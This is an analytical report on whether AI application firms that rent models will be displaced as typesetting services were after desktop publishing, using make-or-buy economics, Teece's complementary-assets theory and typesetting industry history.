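# When firms that replaced a profession are displaced by the next technology, and what this means for AI

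## The claim and the terms it uses

Second displacement happens when a company that grew by using one technology to replace a skilled occupation loses its position to a newer technology. This happened in typesetting. Compositors once set type by hand, one metal letter at a time. Firms with typesetting machines took over that work and sold finished type to publishers and advertisers. From the mid-1980s, designers began to set type themselves on personal computers, and the typesetting firms lost most of their trade. In *Consumers outnumber producers* (Seth's Blog, 2026), the marketing writer Seth Godin recalls how angry trained typographers were when the Macintosh made typesetting available to everyone.

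Some writers now expect a similar sequence in artificial intelligence. Companies that sell AI products have started to do or arrange work that used to need a programmer, a designer or a travel agent, and most of them rent the underlying AI from another company. If the typesetting firms are a good guide, many of these companies will be displaced too, perhaps soon. This possibility matters to more people than their investors, because much writing about the future assumes that the companies now ahead in AI will keep the economic power they are gaining.

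### Replacing intermediaries

A *replacing intermediary* is a firm that uses a new technology to do or arrange work that a skilled occupation used to do, and that earns a margin between customers and suppliers. *What kind of disruption?*, by the technology analyst Evans, contrasts earlier technology companies, which sold software to taxi companies and hotels, with Uber and Airbnb, which used software to build new businesses of their own. Uber fits the definition because it arranges the ride itself and keeps a share of the fare, known as its take rate. A company that sells dispatch software to a taxi firm doesn't fit, because it doesn't replace the taxi firm.

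*Second displacement* occurs when a firm that replaced a profession loses its position because a later technology lets others do without it. "Position" means the place in the transaction that earned the firm a margin. A firm can lose its position and still exist for decades, smaller or in another line of business, so bankruptcy is too strict a test.

The term overlaps with *disintermediation*, in which customers and suppliers deal with each other directly instead of through a firm. But a second displacement can also happen when a new intermediary replaces the old one, or when customers start doing the work themselves, as the designers did.

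### Similar patterns that are something else

When one company loses to another, it is usually not a case of second displacement. Battelle Media's *The Rhymes of Tech History* (2026) describes the software market of the early personal computer, where Microsoft Word competed with WordPerfect, WordStar, MacWrite, MultiMate and dozens of smaller word processors. This was ordinary competition between similar firms, because someone who gave up WordStar for Word still bought a word processor from a software company.

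Creative destruction, the economist Joseph Schumpeter's term for the way new products and methods keep ruining old ones, is a much broader idea than the claim in this report. Seth Godin gives an example from his own career in *Job churn*, a post on Seth's Blog. As a book packager, he had put together reference works such as the *Information Please Business Almanac*, some of them at great cost, and the web destroyed that business by making many of them obsolete. This fits only half of the pattern, because the almanac had not grown by replacing a skilled occupation.

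The displacement of workers is easy to confuse with the displacement of firms because the same technology often causes both. The economist Autor (2024) explains wages by the scarcity of expertise. In Autor's example, American air traffic controllers earned a median of $132,250 in 2022 and crossing guards $33,380, although both prevent collisions, because few people can do the first job and almost anyone can do the second. Autor lists typesetting among the skills that once earned a premium and no longer do, but this claim does not cover what happened to the firms that employed typesetters. The programmer Willison (2023) makes a comparable point about graphic designers, many of whom lost their main income when office staff with desktop publishing software took over flyers, menus and price lists, a change that did not require any intermediary to be displaced.

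Ride-hailing shows why drivers and firms need separate accounts. Wilkins (2026), in *After Uber Destroyed Taxi Cabs, Drivers Now Face the Existential Threat*, reports on drivers who are organizing against self-driving cars. The drivers could lose their living while Uber keeps taking bookings, now for driverless cars. Uber could also lose its place in the market, and only that outcome would be a second displacement.

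Displacement by a new technology is hardest to distinguish from a platform owner taking over what smaller firms built on its platform. Fortune (2026) describes the case of Pebble, a smartwatch maker. Apple reserved for itself the deepest connections to the iPhone, including notifications, payments and health data. It also rejected an iPhone version of f.lux, a program that reduces blue light from screens at night, and later built the same function into the phone. In both cases, Apple's control of the phone harmed the smaller firm. With AI the two patterns can occur together, since the company that supplies the new technology may also compete with the firms that rent it. One way to separate them is to ask whether customers could still have done without the smaller firm if the supplier had offered everyone the plain technology on equal terms. If so, the technology displaced the firm. If customers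 left only because the supplier bundled a rival product or closed off access, the cause was the supplier's control of the platform.

### The layers of the AI industry

Several kinds of company are involved in supplying an AI product. *Compute suppliers* sell chips, data centres and cloud capacity. *Model makers* such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google use that capacity to train large AI models, then sell access to them. *AI application firms* use the models to build products for customers, such as tools that draft contracts or edit code. These firms usually rent a model through an API, the interface that connects one company's software to another's model, and pay by the amount of text the model processes.

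*The Last Gasps of the Rent Seeking Class* (geohot, 2026) divides the chain more finely, into five tiers: electricity, chip manufacturing, chip design and its software, models, and applications. The three-tier version combines the first three, which loses little when the dispute is mostly about models and applications.

These categories overlap, though. Google designs chips, trains models and sells finished products. OpenAI and Anthropic rent out their models and also sell their own applications, so an application firm's supplier may also be its competitor. Some makers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so an application firm can use these models without renting them from the maker.

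People in the industry often call application firms "wrappers". GV's *Long Live the Wrapper* says the word is a dismissive term for a thin product that sits on top of somebody else's model and could easily be absorbed by it. According to the essay, the term reflects a belief that companies closer to the source of the intelligence have more control and capture more of the value.

*Value capture* is the share of a technology's benefit that a firm keeps as profit. It can be small even when the benefit is large. Suppose an application saves a small law firm $1,000 of work a month. The law firm pays $100 a month for it, of which $75 goes to the model maker. The law firm is $900 better off, and the application firm has $25 left before paying its own staff. If a rival then drives the price down to $80 and the model maker still takes $75, the application creates just as much value, but the law firm's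 share rises to $920 and the application firm's falls to $5.

Whole industries can work like this. The investor Jerry Neumann, writing in Colossus, contrasts the shipping container with information technology, which made thousands of founders, employees and investors rich. Containers were also revolutionary, but their value spread so thinly that, by Neumann's account, they made one founder rich for a while and one investor slightly richer.

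Some founders of application firms have started to worry about the same thing. The Chinese journalist 祝 (2026) reports in *有用户，有收入，AI 应用却不是好生意* (roughly, "Users and revenue, but AI applications are not a good business") that Kuse, an AI workspace, was gaining more than ten thousand users a day in early 2026 while its founder, Wu Xiankun, tried to slow its growth. Each new user got a free trial worth several dollars, and Kuse had to pay model and cloud companies for the computing. Wu questioned the value of getting bigger if growth only passed more revenue to those companies.

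### The comparison in print

The best-known version of the comparison is about travel. PYMNTS's *AI Travel Agents Pack a Threat for Travel Aggregators* summarises a *Harvard Business Review* article whose central claim is that AI threatens to do to Expedia and Booking.com what they did to traditional travel agents. More than two decades ago, the booking sites connected scattered hotels and flights with a mass of customers. An AI agent, meaning software that carries out a task by itself, could now compare options and book directly with the hotel or airline. The consultancy Innosight, which offers copies of the article, presents online travel as a preview for other businesses that depend on search and aggregation.

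The *Harvard Business Review* article also makes a milder claim. Wroten (2026), in *Will the disruptors be disrupted?*, quotes its warning that AI tools are starting to "displace the gateway function that aggregators depend on", but notes that, according to the article, those tools still send travellers to a booking site to complete the purchase. In that case, the sites would keep the sale but lose the earlier stage, where they could influence a traveller's choice and sell extras. Their margins would shrink, and whether this amounts to a second displacement depends on how much. The stronger outcome has not clearly happened. Skift, a travel news service, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had stepped back from sales inside ChatGPT and that shares in Expedia and Booking had risen.

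The blogger lmorchard (2025), who used to write technical books, saw the same sequence in that trade. Programmers stopped buying the books when the web, and especially the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, gave them the answers they needed. Now they ask AI models, and use of Stack Overflow has collapsed. lmorchard doesn't claim to know what follows from this. The example is an imperfect match, because Stack Overflow took readers from publishers at least as much as it took work from a profession.

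### The five premises

Put together as an argument, the comparison has five steps.

1. Firms that gained by replacing a profession have often lost their place to the next technology.
2. The cause was that the next technology made cheap the thing whose scarcity those firms lived on.
3. AI application firms live on a similar scarcity.
4. So most of them will not last as independent firms.
5. So forecasts that give lasting economic power to today's winners should carry less weight.

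Premises 1 and 2 are about history, and premise 3 applies that history to AI. The other two are predictions, or advice about predictions. Different evidence would count against each.

To test the word "often" in Premise 1, we need to count the replacing intermediaries that survived the next technology as well as those that fell. The premise would be much weaker if as many survived as fell, or if these firms lost their place no more frequently than other firms of the same age. Hardcore Software's *Death of Software. Nah* gives a reason to look for survivors. The personal computer was expected to replace the mainframe, but companies connected their PCs to mainframes and still do. The mainframe is a product, not an intermediary, but premature announcements of death could easily affect the record of firms too.

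A case where a firm fell because of, say, debt or a change in the law while its scarce thing stayed scarce would weaken premise 2. A case where the scarce thing became cheap and the firm did well anyway would weaken the argument more, because it would mean that cheapness alone doesn't predict which firms fall.

What application firms sell matters for premise 3. If they sell the skill of turning a general model into a working product, better models may well make that skill cheap. In *AI Is Cannibalising SaaS*, the software developer Maguire (2026) describes giving up three product ideas in one afternoon, all of them tools for answering questions from a collection of documents. General models already knew the public documents, Microsoft's Copilot already handled companies' internal ones, and developers, the last group Maguire considered selling to, could get an AI tool to write the code. But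 private data and compliance work for regulated companies held their value, although Maguire thinks the compliance gap is shrinking.

Such private data is a *complementary asset*, something other than the invention that a firm needs to profit from the invention. Complementary assets can gain value when the technology gets cheaper. Forward Future's *No, Anthropic Won't Be the Only Company Left* compares model makers to railways and application firms to Sears, the mail-order retailer that shipped its goods by rail. Sears's sales grew from $750,000 in 1895 to $50 million in 1907. It used transport as an input and had the customers, so it didn't depend on transport being scarce. Premise 3 therefore depends mainly on whether cheap intelligence replaces what an application firm sells or is an input to it. Evidence that most application firms are in Sears's position would count against the premise.

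Premise 4 has outright supporters, including Jeff McMillan. In *Bad news*, an August 2026 opinion piece in TechRadar, he counts more than 70,000 AI companies and expects most of them to be gone within five years. That could come true without supporting the argument, because young companies fail at high rates in every industry. To support it, application firms would have to disappear faster than young software firms normally do, and for the reason given in premise 2. If many of them were still independent and profitable after several more generations of models, that would count against the premise. A firm that sells itself to a model maker has not lasted as an independent firm, even if its founders become rich. By contrast, GV, a venture capital firm, points out that Airbnb, Uber and TikTok never owned the technology breakthroughs they were built on. GV's interest in such start-ups is a reason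 to check its examples, but not to dismiss them.

The step to premise 5 is the largest in the argument, because premise 4 is about application firms, while many of the forecasts concern other layers. Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money*, for example, considers a future in which a handful of AI companies hold most of the wealth and power. That future could become more likely even if every application firm failed, because the model makers might pick up their customers. Premise 5 therefore needs its own evidence that model makers are exposed. Normal Tech's *Up the Stack* argues that because the leading models are much alike and customers can switch cheaply, competition should push the price of using a model towards the cost of running it. Evidence that model makers hold something the next technology won't make cheap would count against premise 5.

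Some forecasts don't depend on any particular company. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* claims that AI makes capital an ever more general substitute for human labour, so that money buys more results and people without money lose power. An investor can sell shares in a declining company and buy shares in its successor. If past displacements mostly moved wealth between firms but left it with the same owners, premise 5 would give no reason to doubt such a forecast, even if the first four premises were true.

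## How an intermediary earns its margin and loses it

Premise 2 says that intermediaries that replaced a profession fell because a new technology made their scarce thing cheap. This is easiest to see when the scarce thing is a machine. A firm buys an expensive machine and sells its output to customers, who keep paying as long as that costs them less than buying the same machine and doing the work themselves. The firm's margin therefore depends partly on the price of equipment that somebody else makes.

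### The choice between making and buying

Suppose a customer needs *q* units of work a year and an intermediary charges *p* for each. To do the work in-house, the customer would pay a fixed cost *F* each year, for equipment and for people who can run it, plus *c* for each unit. Buying costs *pq* in total, and in-house work costs *F* + *cq*. If *p* is above *c*, in-house work is cheaper when

*q* > *F* / (*p* − *c*)

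and the most the intermediary can charge this customer is

*p* = *c* + *F*/*q*.

In an example with invented numbers, *c* is $8 and the customer needs 1,000 units a year. If *F* is $64,000, the customer will pay up to $72 a unit. If new equipment then lowers *F* to $8,000, the limit drops to $16. Even if the intermediary works as well as before and the customer needs just as much work, any price above $16 now gives the customer a reason to leave.

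The intermediary would lose money if it bought the new equipment too and charged less than $16 a unit, even though it can spread one machine over many customers. If it has 50 customers of this size, its old $64,000 machine costs it only $1.28 a unit. But it also has costs that an in-house department avoids, such as salespeople, couriers and corrections that go back and forth. Suppose these come to $10 a unit, another invented figure. With the old machine, its total cost is $19.28 a unit, far below the $72 limit. With the new machine, its cost falls to $18.16, which is above the new limit of $16. Sharing a machine used to save the customer more than $60 a unit, but now it saves less than $8, which doesn't cover the $10 cost of dealing with an outside firm.

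A fall in *c* harms the intermediary less than a fall in *F*. If better software cut *c* from $8 to $3 for everyone, the customer's limit and the intermediary's cost would both drop by $5, so the gap between them wouldn't change.

Customers don't all leave at once. A customer that needs only 400 units a year would still pay up to $28 after the change, so the intermediary could keep its small customers at a profit while the big ones left. It would then have to spread its overheads over much less volume.

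The main objection to this calculation is that it assumes *q* is known and the two kinds of work are equally good. A customer that buys the $8,000 equipment expecting to need 1,000 units, but needs only 200, pays $48 a unit. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, the economist David Teece notes that a company that contracts for a capability avoids upfront capital spending and takes on less risk. Teece is writing about innovators who need a manufacturer or distributor, but a customer choosing between a supplier and its own department faces the same trade-off. Some customers will therefore keep buying at prices somewhat above the limit. This makes the formula better at predicting which way the margin will move than when a firm will be displaced.

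### Teece's account of who profits

An intermediary may own more than equipment. Teece's chapter, a revised version of a 1986 paper, explains why companies that introduce an innovation often earn less from it than imitators or distributors do. Who profits depends in large part on how easily others can copy the innovation and who owns the complementary assets needed to sell it.

The law or the nature of the knowledge can make an innovation hard to copy. Coca-Cola has kept its formula secret for generations. Teece's example of the opposite extreme is the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for finding the best use of limited resources, which anyone who has read it can use. Patents help less than people tend to assume, because competitors can often "invent around" them at modest cost. An innovator with strong protection has time to build or buy the complementary assets it needs. Without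 that protection, the profit tends to go to whoever already owns those assets.

Teece divides these assets by how closely they are tied to the innovation:

- *Generic* assets need no tailoring. A factory can make a new running shoe with mostly general-purpose equipment, apart from the moulds for the soles.
- *Specialised* assets involve dependence in one direction. Container shipping relied heavily on trucks, but a trucking company could switch from containers to flatbeds at low cost.
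- *Co-specialised* assets depend on the innovation as much as it depends on them. Mazda's rotary engine needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed rotary engines to repair.

The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner but lacked the assets needed to profit from it. It introduced the scanner in the United States in 1973. Hospitals needed training and servicing to use such a complicated machine, and EMI couldn't supply enough of either. General Electric and Technicare already sold medical equipment and had service networks, and they could copy the scanner's main features once it was on the market. By 1978 EMI had lost the lead to Technicare, which General Electric soon overtook. In 1979 EMI's engineer Godfrey Hounsfield shared a Nobel Prize for the invention, and the collapse of the scanner business forced EMI to accept a takeover. The case isn't a clean test of how much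 those assets mattered, because American hospitals needed federal approval for such expensive purchases from 1977, and the market shrank while EMI was losing its lead.

Most intermediaries that replaced a profession did not invent the technology they used. They are closer to General Electric's position because they have customers, trained staff, or equipment that others lack. A new technology hurts an intermediary when it turns that asset into something anyone can buy, and helps when it requires a specialised asset the intermediary owns. Premise 2 is about the first case, and the second is a reason to expect some intermediaries to survive.

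Some evidence suggests that the type of asset matters. Rothaermel and Hill (2005), in *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets*, followed four industries over 26 years, in each of which a change made established firms' technical skills obsolete. They expected established firms as a group to do worse afterwards if the new technology needed only generic assets, and better if it needed specialised ones, and their results broadly agreed. Makers of electromechanical calculators, for example, saw their service and sales operations lose their value along with their engineering, because electronic calculators were so reliable that they needed no servicing, and ordinary office-equipment shops could sell them. However, four industries is a small sample, and none of this is direct evidence about intermediaries.

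Teece (2018) acknowledges in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy* that the original account dealt with one product at one level of an industry, whereas some technologies, such as artificial intelligence, feed into many products at once. Much of the software for deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, was free for anyone to use, so in Teece's view a company needed good data and a distinct product of its own to profit from it.

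I think prediction is the harder problem. EMI, for example, was slow to realise that training and servicing mattered at all.

### Losing the knowledge or losing the means to sell it

A new technology can also damage one part of a firm and leave the rest intact. *Discontinuities, competition, and cooperation* (Cozzolino and Rothaermel, 2018) separates two kinds of damage. A core-knowledge discontinuity makes what the firm knows how to produce obsolete. A complementary-asset discontinuity makes its means of manufacturing, distributing or selling obsolete. Combining the two gives four situations.

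| Is the old core knowledge still needed? | Are the old complementary assets still needed? | What Cozzolino and Rothaermel expect | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Established firms go on competing with one another | Gradual improvements to an existing product |
| No | Yes | Established firms ally with newcomers or buy them | Drug companies after biotechnology |
| Yes | No | Established firms cooperate with one another | Newspapers and universities after the internet |
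| No | No | Newcomers tend to replace established firms | Video rental chains after streaming |

Biotechnology start-ups had new ways of discovering drugs but lacked the sales forces of the big drug companies, which knew little about genetic engineering. Patents protected the start-ups well enough that they could license their discoveries without much fear of theft. When protection is weak, Cozzolino and Rothaermel expect the established firm to buy the newcomer. Their example comes from Mary Tripsas's study of typesetter makers, in which a font library helped the leading firm survive several changes of machine.

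The bottom row is the dangerous one for an intermediary, because a firm that has lost both its special knowledge and its route to customers has nothing to offer a newcomer.

The trouble with the scheme is that the same technology can fall in different rows for different firms. Cozzolino and Verona (2022), in *Responding to Complementary-Asset Discontinuities*, point out that computer typesetting made publishers' production equipment obsolete but devalued the core knowledge of firms that made typesetting machines. So we have to choose a firm before we can classify the change. Keeping the core knowledge doesn't guarantee an income either. Journalists could report as well as before when newspapers moved online, but in 2011 American newspapers lost about ten dollars of print revenue for every dollar they gained from digital. Cozzolino and Rothaermel's paper also leaves its propositions for others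 to test, and its examples only illustrate the scheme.

### Three routes to second displacement

An intermediary that replaced a profession can lose its position in three ways. The first, described by the make-or-buy formula, is that customers take the work in-house when the fixed cost of doing it falls far enough. The intermediary can slow this loss by cutting its price or by concentrating on customers too small to buy the equipment.

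A new product can also remove the need for the work. In the formula, *q* falls towards zero, and then no price is low enough to save the business. People who repaired mechanical calculators for a living faced this when electronic ones arrived. Their customers no longer needed the repairs, so they had to find something else to sell.

In other cases the work is still necessary and customers still don't do it themselves, but suppliers or platforms reach them directly because connecting the two sides has become cheap. Rensmann and Klein (2011), in *Sarkar, Butler & Steinfield (1995) "Intermediaries and Cybermediaries" Revisited*, cite a 1995 calculation that the price of a shirt could fall by more than 60 per cent if the manufacturer did without wholesalers and retailers. An intermediary can survive this if it still finds customers more cheaply than suppliers can, or if customers prefer to compare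 many suppliers in one place.

The routes can overlap. Streaming removed the need to borrow a videotape and also let platforms reach people at home directly. It still helps to distinguish the routes because each has different evidence. Falling equipment costs point to in-house work, falling demand points to a product that removes the need, and a growing share of direct sales points to suppliers bypassing the firm.

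### Do intermediaries come back?

In the late 1980s several researchers predicted that computer networks would make direct dealing so cheap that brokers would become unnecessary. Sarkar, Butler and Steinfield (1998), in *Cybermediaries in Electronic Marketspace*, argued instead that intermediaries would keep a key role in electronic markets. Their earlier work, which Rensmann and Klein review, compares the cost of a direct deal between producer and customer with the combined cost of two deals, one between the producer and an intermediary and one between the intermediary and the customer. A network lowers all of these costs. If it lowers the cost of the direct deal most, the intermediary may disappear. If it lowers the costs of dealing through an intermediary more, one can appear in a market where producers and customers used to deal directly.

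*Strategies for Internet Middlemen in the Intermediation/Disintermediation/Reintermediation Cycle* (Chircu and Kauffman, 1999) describes this as a sequence. *Intermediation* occurs when a firm steps between two parties that used to deal directly, or between one of them and an existing middleman. *Disintermediation* occurs when an established middleman loses its place, and *reintermediation* when it wins a place back, usually by copying the newcomer's technology. Chircu and Kauffman thought a powerful traditional firm was very likely to win its place back, because technology alone is easy to imitate. The newcomer might then become a technology supplier to the older firms. They also expected the cycle to repeat as new technologies arrived.

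Their cases date from the first years of online shopping. Car dealers initially saw the website AutoByTel as a threat, but many then paid to be on it and received orders through it. In bookselling, Amazon had signed up some 60,000 other websites to send it buyers in return for a share of the revenue, and Barnes & Noble launched a similar programme. The dealers' case fits the cycle well, but the booksellers' fits less well because Barnes & Noble copied the technology and Amazon still became by far the larger bookseller.

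The definition of reintermediation matters for premise 1 because only the old firm's return counts as survival, not its replacement by a new middleman. Forecasts that "intermediaries will always be needed" may well be right, but they don't imply that any particular intermediary will survive.

The main weakness of Chircu and Kauffman's cycle is that it sets no time limit for recovery. Rensmann and Klein criticize the earlier cost model for not explaining how far a market will shift or under what conditions. They found that direct sales and several layers of intermediaries coexisted in tourism. The same criticism applies to the cycle. A displaced firm that hasn't recovered might be at an early stage or might never recover, so no case could ever count against the theory.

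### Where the profit goes

When an intermediary loses its margin, another firm may gain it. Clayton Christensen, the Harvard professor known for the theory of disruptive innovation, claimed that when profits disappear at one layer of an industry, they tend to reappear at an adjacent one. The business publication Every treats "the conservation of attractive profits" and "the conservation of modularity" as two names for this idea.

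Christensen set out the mechanism in a 2004 talk, which Asymco's *Ten years ago* (2014) reproduces. While a product isn't yet good enough for its customers, the company that designs all the parts to work together has the advantage, and its suppliers earn little. Once the product is more than good enough, customers care more about quick delivery and getting exactly the version they want. Companies then build it from standard parts. Any assembler can buy the same parts, so assemblers struggle to charge more than their rivals, and the profit moves to the makers of the parts that still limit performance.

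Computers are the main example. *Skate to Where the Money Will Be*, by Christensen, Raynor and Verlinden, reports that IBM had 70 per cent of the mainframe market and 95 per cent of its profits in the early 1980s, when it decided to buy the processor and operating system for its personal computer from other companies. Those suppliers, Intel and Microsoft, went on to take most of the computer industry's profits.

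A second displacement does not necessarily conserve profit, so an investor cannot count on finding it in the next layer. In the invented example above, a customer that used to pay the full $72 a unit spends $56,000 a year less with the new equipment. If several companies make the equipment, competition leaves that saving with the customer. Profit would move to the adjacent layer only if a sole maker charged more for the equipment and kept part of the saving.

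In the past, the saving has sometimes gone to customers. Teece argues that the pioneers of very widely used technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. Shipping containers made few people rich, but one estimate Teece cites is that their adoption between 1967 and 1982 raised the value of trade among 22 countries by 1,240 per cent.

Even when profit moves, people disagree about where it goes. Christensen told the 2004 audience that Red Hat, which sold a version of the free operating system Linux, made its money one layer up, in software that kept the system running. The publisher Tim O'Reilly disagreed, saying Red Hat's real skill was assembling the system. Forecasting is harder than explaining an existing company's profits. Christensen also expected profits in the car industry to move from the carmakers to the makers of large subsystems, and mentioned Delphi,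 formerly part of General Motors, and Dana. Delphi filed for bankruptcy in 2005 and Dana in 2006. Delphi had inherited high labour costs from General Motors, so its failure doesn't refute the theory, but an investor who had chosen those two companies based on the forecast would have lost heavily.

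## When customers take the work in-house: typesetting and computer bureaus

Typesetting firms lost their customers when the equipment became cheap enough for those customers to own. Typesetting went through several generations of machines in a hundred years, and for most of that time the firms bought each new machine and stayed in business.

### From metal type to photographs

Until the 1880s compositors set type by hand, and after printing somebody had to clean the metal letters and sort them back into their cases. Steam presses had already made printing much faster, so typesetting was the bottleneck, as Brown (2022) explains in *Out of Sorts*, a history of typographic labour. Compositors had scarce skills and a strong union.

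The engineer Ottmar Mergenthaler presented a working Linotype in 1886. An operator typed a line on a keyboard, and the machine assembled the letter moulds, spaced them to fill the line, cast the line in molten metal and returned the moulds to their places. By one estimate, each Linotype could replace seven or eight typesetters. The saving seems to have been smaller in practice. In 1889 the *New York Tribune*, which had financed the invention, reported that fewer than fifty men did work that would otherwise have taken more than a hundred. By January 1894, 70 union branches had reported 2,071 people displaced, while another 185 branches had not yet seen a machine. Newspapers later grew enough to steady employment, and union members secured the job of operating the Linotypes.

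The *Tribune* owned its machines, but many advertising agencies, publishers and small printers bought type from companies that had Linotypes or similar machines and large collections of metal fonts. Customers who needed type only occasionally could not justify buying their own machine and fonts. Frank Romano, a historian of printing who writes for the trade news site WhatTheyThink, says these typesetting services began when the machines arrived and did best between the 1930s and the 1950s. At their peak there were about 4,000 of them in North America.

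Phototypesetting replaced molten metal with photography. Light shone through a transparent image of each letter onto light-sensitive paper or film. According to In-plant Impressions, the Intertype Fotosetter of 1949 worked like a metal-casting machine but photographed each letter instead of casting it. The Photon 200B followed in 1954 and was much faster. A phototypesetter could enlarge or reduce one master image with a lens, so shops no longer needed a separate font for every size, as they had with metal type. They also no longer had to store and melt metal.

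Photographic typesetting replaced metal type slowly. Early photographic type was poor, and Intertype kept making metal-casting machines until at least 1967, as linotype.wiki records. *The New York Times* cast its last type in July 1978. According to *You're as Cold as Type*, photographic and cathode-ray machines did not fully replace the Linotype until the 1980s.

Typesetting services survived this change because they could buy the new machines, and Romano describes them as a major market for the manufacturers. The equipment was still expensive, and somebody had to retype the customer's manuscript before it could be typeset. Brown thinks the industry depended on this gap between writing and printing.

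People had tried to do without specialist typesetters before. During a strike that began in 1947, the *Chicago Tribune* had office typists produce its columns on special typewriters, then pasted up the results and photographed them. The pages were often late and badly spaced. On the front page that wrongly announced President Truman's defeat, five lines were upside down. The paper dropped the method when the strike ended in 1949. In 1977 an advertisement for the AlphaComp, a small phototypesetter for offices, claimed that a secretary could match a professional after a couple of hours' instruction. Some companies started producing their own forms and newsletters on such machines, but the typesetting services stayed in business.

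### Desktop publishing and the bureaus that followed

In the spring of 1985 Romano attended the launch of what Paul Brainerd, of the software company Aldus, called desktop publishing. The system combined an Apple Macintosh, Aldus's page-layout program PageMaker and fonts from Linotype's library. A laser printer produced proofs at 300 dots per inch, and a Linotype imagesetter produced final copy at 1,200.

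PostScript, a computer language from the software company Adobe, describes a page in terms that any compatible device can interpret, so a designer could check a page on the cheap printer and send the same file to the expensive one. Before PostScript, digital fonts ran on incompatible proprietary machines, according to Type Network's *Typography, from feudalism to democracy*.

Designers could now choose fonts and arrange pages without a typesetting machine, and nobody had to retype the text. Setting type well was still a scarce skill, but customers left the typesetters before their own work was as good as the work they had been buying. Romano remembers that designers who used to cover proofs with corrections suddenly lowered their standards. The quality returned later, as the layout programs QuarkXPress and InDesign automated more of the typesetter's judgement.

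People who knew the trade well could foresee part of this. John Seybold founded the first computer-typesetting bureau in 1963. His book *The World of Digital Typesetting* (Seybold, 1984), published the year the Macintosh went on sale, discusses editors and writers whose own keystrokes would feed straight into the typesetting system. But the introduction also says that "we simply do not know where all of this is leading".

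Designers still couldn't afford an imagesetter. At the 1985 launch, Romano sat near the owners of a chain of copy shops in the San Francisco Bay Area, who pictured designers proofing pages on their own laser printers and then sending out disks for high-resolution output. This business became known as the PostScript service bureau. McIlroy recalls in *The New World of Offshoring and Automation* that many typesetting firms became such bureaus. They had lost the typing and layout work but still owned the imagesetters their customers needed.

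That position soon weakened too. Bureaus sold the film that printers used to make plates. Printers began to produce the film themselves, which McIlroy says forced many bureaus out of business. Printers then adopted computer-to-plate systems, which Romano dates from 1991 and which use a laser to write the page directly onto the metal plate. By the time the US government's careers guide *Prepress Technicians and Workers* reported 2006 employment figures, most of the printing industry had switched. Printers that had switched no longer needed film, and most of the remaining bureaus closed.

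A typesetting firm that reacted promptly in 1985 may have gained only ten or fifteen years, because its customers took over the layout, then printers took over the film, and finally a new process made film unnecessary. The printers didn't keep the extra work for long either. WhatTheyThink's *Number of Employees per US Commercial Printing Establishment* says that desktop publishing, direct-to-plate systems and digital printing have nearly eliminated the need for prepress departments, which prepare pages for the press.

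### How much of the trade disappeared

In Romano's account, only a few typesetting services were left by 1995, and they specialised in proofreading and in coding text for computers. McIlroy says desktop publishing "shrank the industry a great deal", but disagrees with the common view that it killed the industry. McIlroy remembers roughly 6,000 North American firms offering typesetting in 1984. That is about 50% more than Romano's peak, perhaps because it includes printers that set type as a sideline.

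Official figures support McIlroy on the main point. The Census Bureau's *1997 Economic Census* lists 2,069 typesetting establishments in the United States, with 27,755 employees and shipments worth $2.35 billion. OSHA's *Description for 2791* defines the category as businesses that mainly set type for the trade, including by computer, so the count may include service bureaus that Romano would no longer have called typesetters. Compared with a peak of 4,000 to 6,000 firms, the census figure suggests that between half and two-thirds had gone. This range is rough because the earlier figures include Canada and one firm can own several establishments.

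Employment continued to fall after that. Joe Webb, also writing for WhatTheyThink, puts employment in prepress trade shops at 70,000 in 1987 and 25,000 about twenty years later. These shops were independent firms that set type, separated colours or made plates. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, covers prepress technicians at all kinds of employer and shows 57,000 full-time workers in 2000, 36,000 in 2010 and 6,000 in 2025. The series is noisy, with 27,000 in 2019 and 12,000 a year later, so the 2025 figure may be too low, but the long decline is clear.

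In *Prepress Technicians and Workers*, the government projected that the occupation, excluding job printers (who also run presses), would shrink by 21 per cent between 2006 and 2016. The number of full-time technicians in the FRED table fell by more than half over those years, although the two sources count workers differently.

Desktop publishing also created a new occupation, which is now shrinking for much the same reason as the old one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted only 8,200 desktop publishers in 2020 and noted that graphic designers, web designers and editors increasingly did the work themselves. It expects another 14 per cent of the jobs to disappear between 2025 and 2035.

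Adobe, Apple and the makers of layout software gained from the change, and so did the customers. Publishers could produce pages more cheaply, and designers could control details they used to describe in written instructions to typesetters. But designers also had to do much of the typesetter's work.

By Webb's count, the number of people working in graphic design firms or as freelance designers rose from about 56,000 to 163,000 in the two decades after 1987. Webb attributes much of this growth to desktop publishing, but some of it would probably have happened anyway, since the web also created a great deal of design work in that period.

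### Why the machine makers lasted longer

The companies that made typesetting machines have a different history from the shops that used them. The two are easy to confuse because the best-known study of the makers, *Unraveling the Process of Creative Destruction* (Tripsas, 1997), refers to "the typesetter industry", where "typesetter" means the machine. The study follows the makers from 1886 to 1990, using both statistical and qualitative evidence.

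After the Linotype and its metal-casting rivals, the typesetting industry went through three radical changes in technology. Phototypesetters arrived in 1949, digital machines that formed letters on a cathode-ray tube in 1965, and imagesetters that drew letters with a laser in 1976. Each change made much of the manufacturers' engineering knowledge obsolete, as the machines moved from mechanical parts to electronics and finally to software.

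Newcomers displaced the established makers in only one of the three changes in technology, even though the established makers built worse machines each time. Engineering alone therefore didn't decide the outcome. *Complementary Assets as Pipes and Prisms* (Wu, Wan and Levinthal, 2013) reports from Tripsas's interviews that the established makers spent at least as much on each new generation as the newcomers did.

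Tripsas explains this by specialised complementary assets, though some of these lost their value. A factory suited to one generation of machine was little help with the next. Sales and service networks became less important as more customers bought typesetters for their own offices. Font libraries kept their value because customers wanted familiar typefaces whatever machine produced them. In *New TM Professor Brings Expertise on How Firms Adapt To Technology*, an interview with *Convergence* at the University of California, Santa Barbara, Tripsas says that rivals found the libraries hard to replicate, which gave the makers time to learn the new technology. She had come to the subject through Adobe, which licensed fonts from Mergenthaler Linotype, some dating from the 1800s.

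Typesetting shops had big font libraries too, but these didn't save them, because competitors could buy the same fonts from the manufacturers and, after 1985, so could customers. Linotype owned the designs, so it could earn money from fonts used on other companies' equipment. The same typeface was therefore a specialised asset for its owner but close to a generic one for a typesetting shop.

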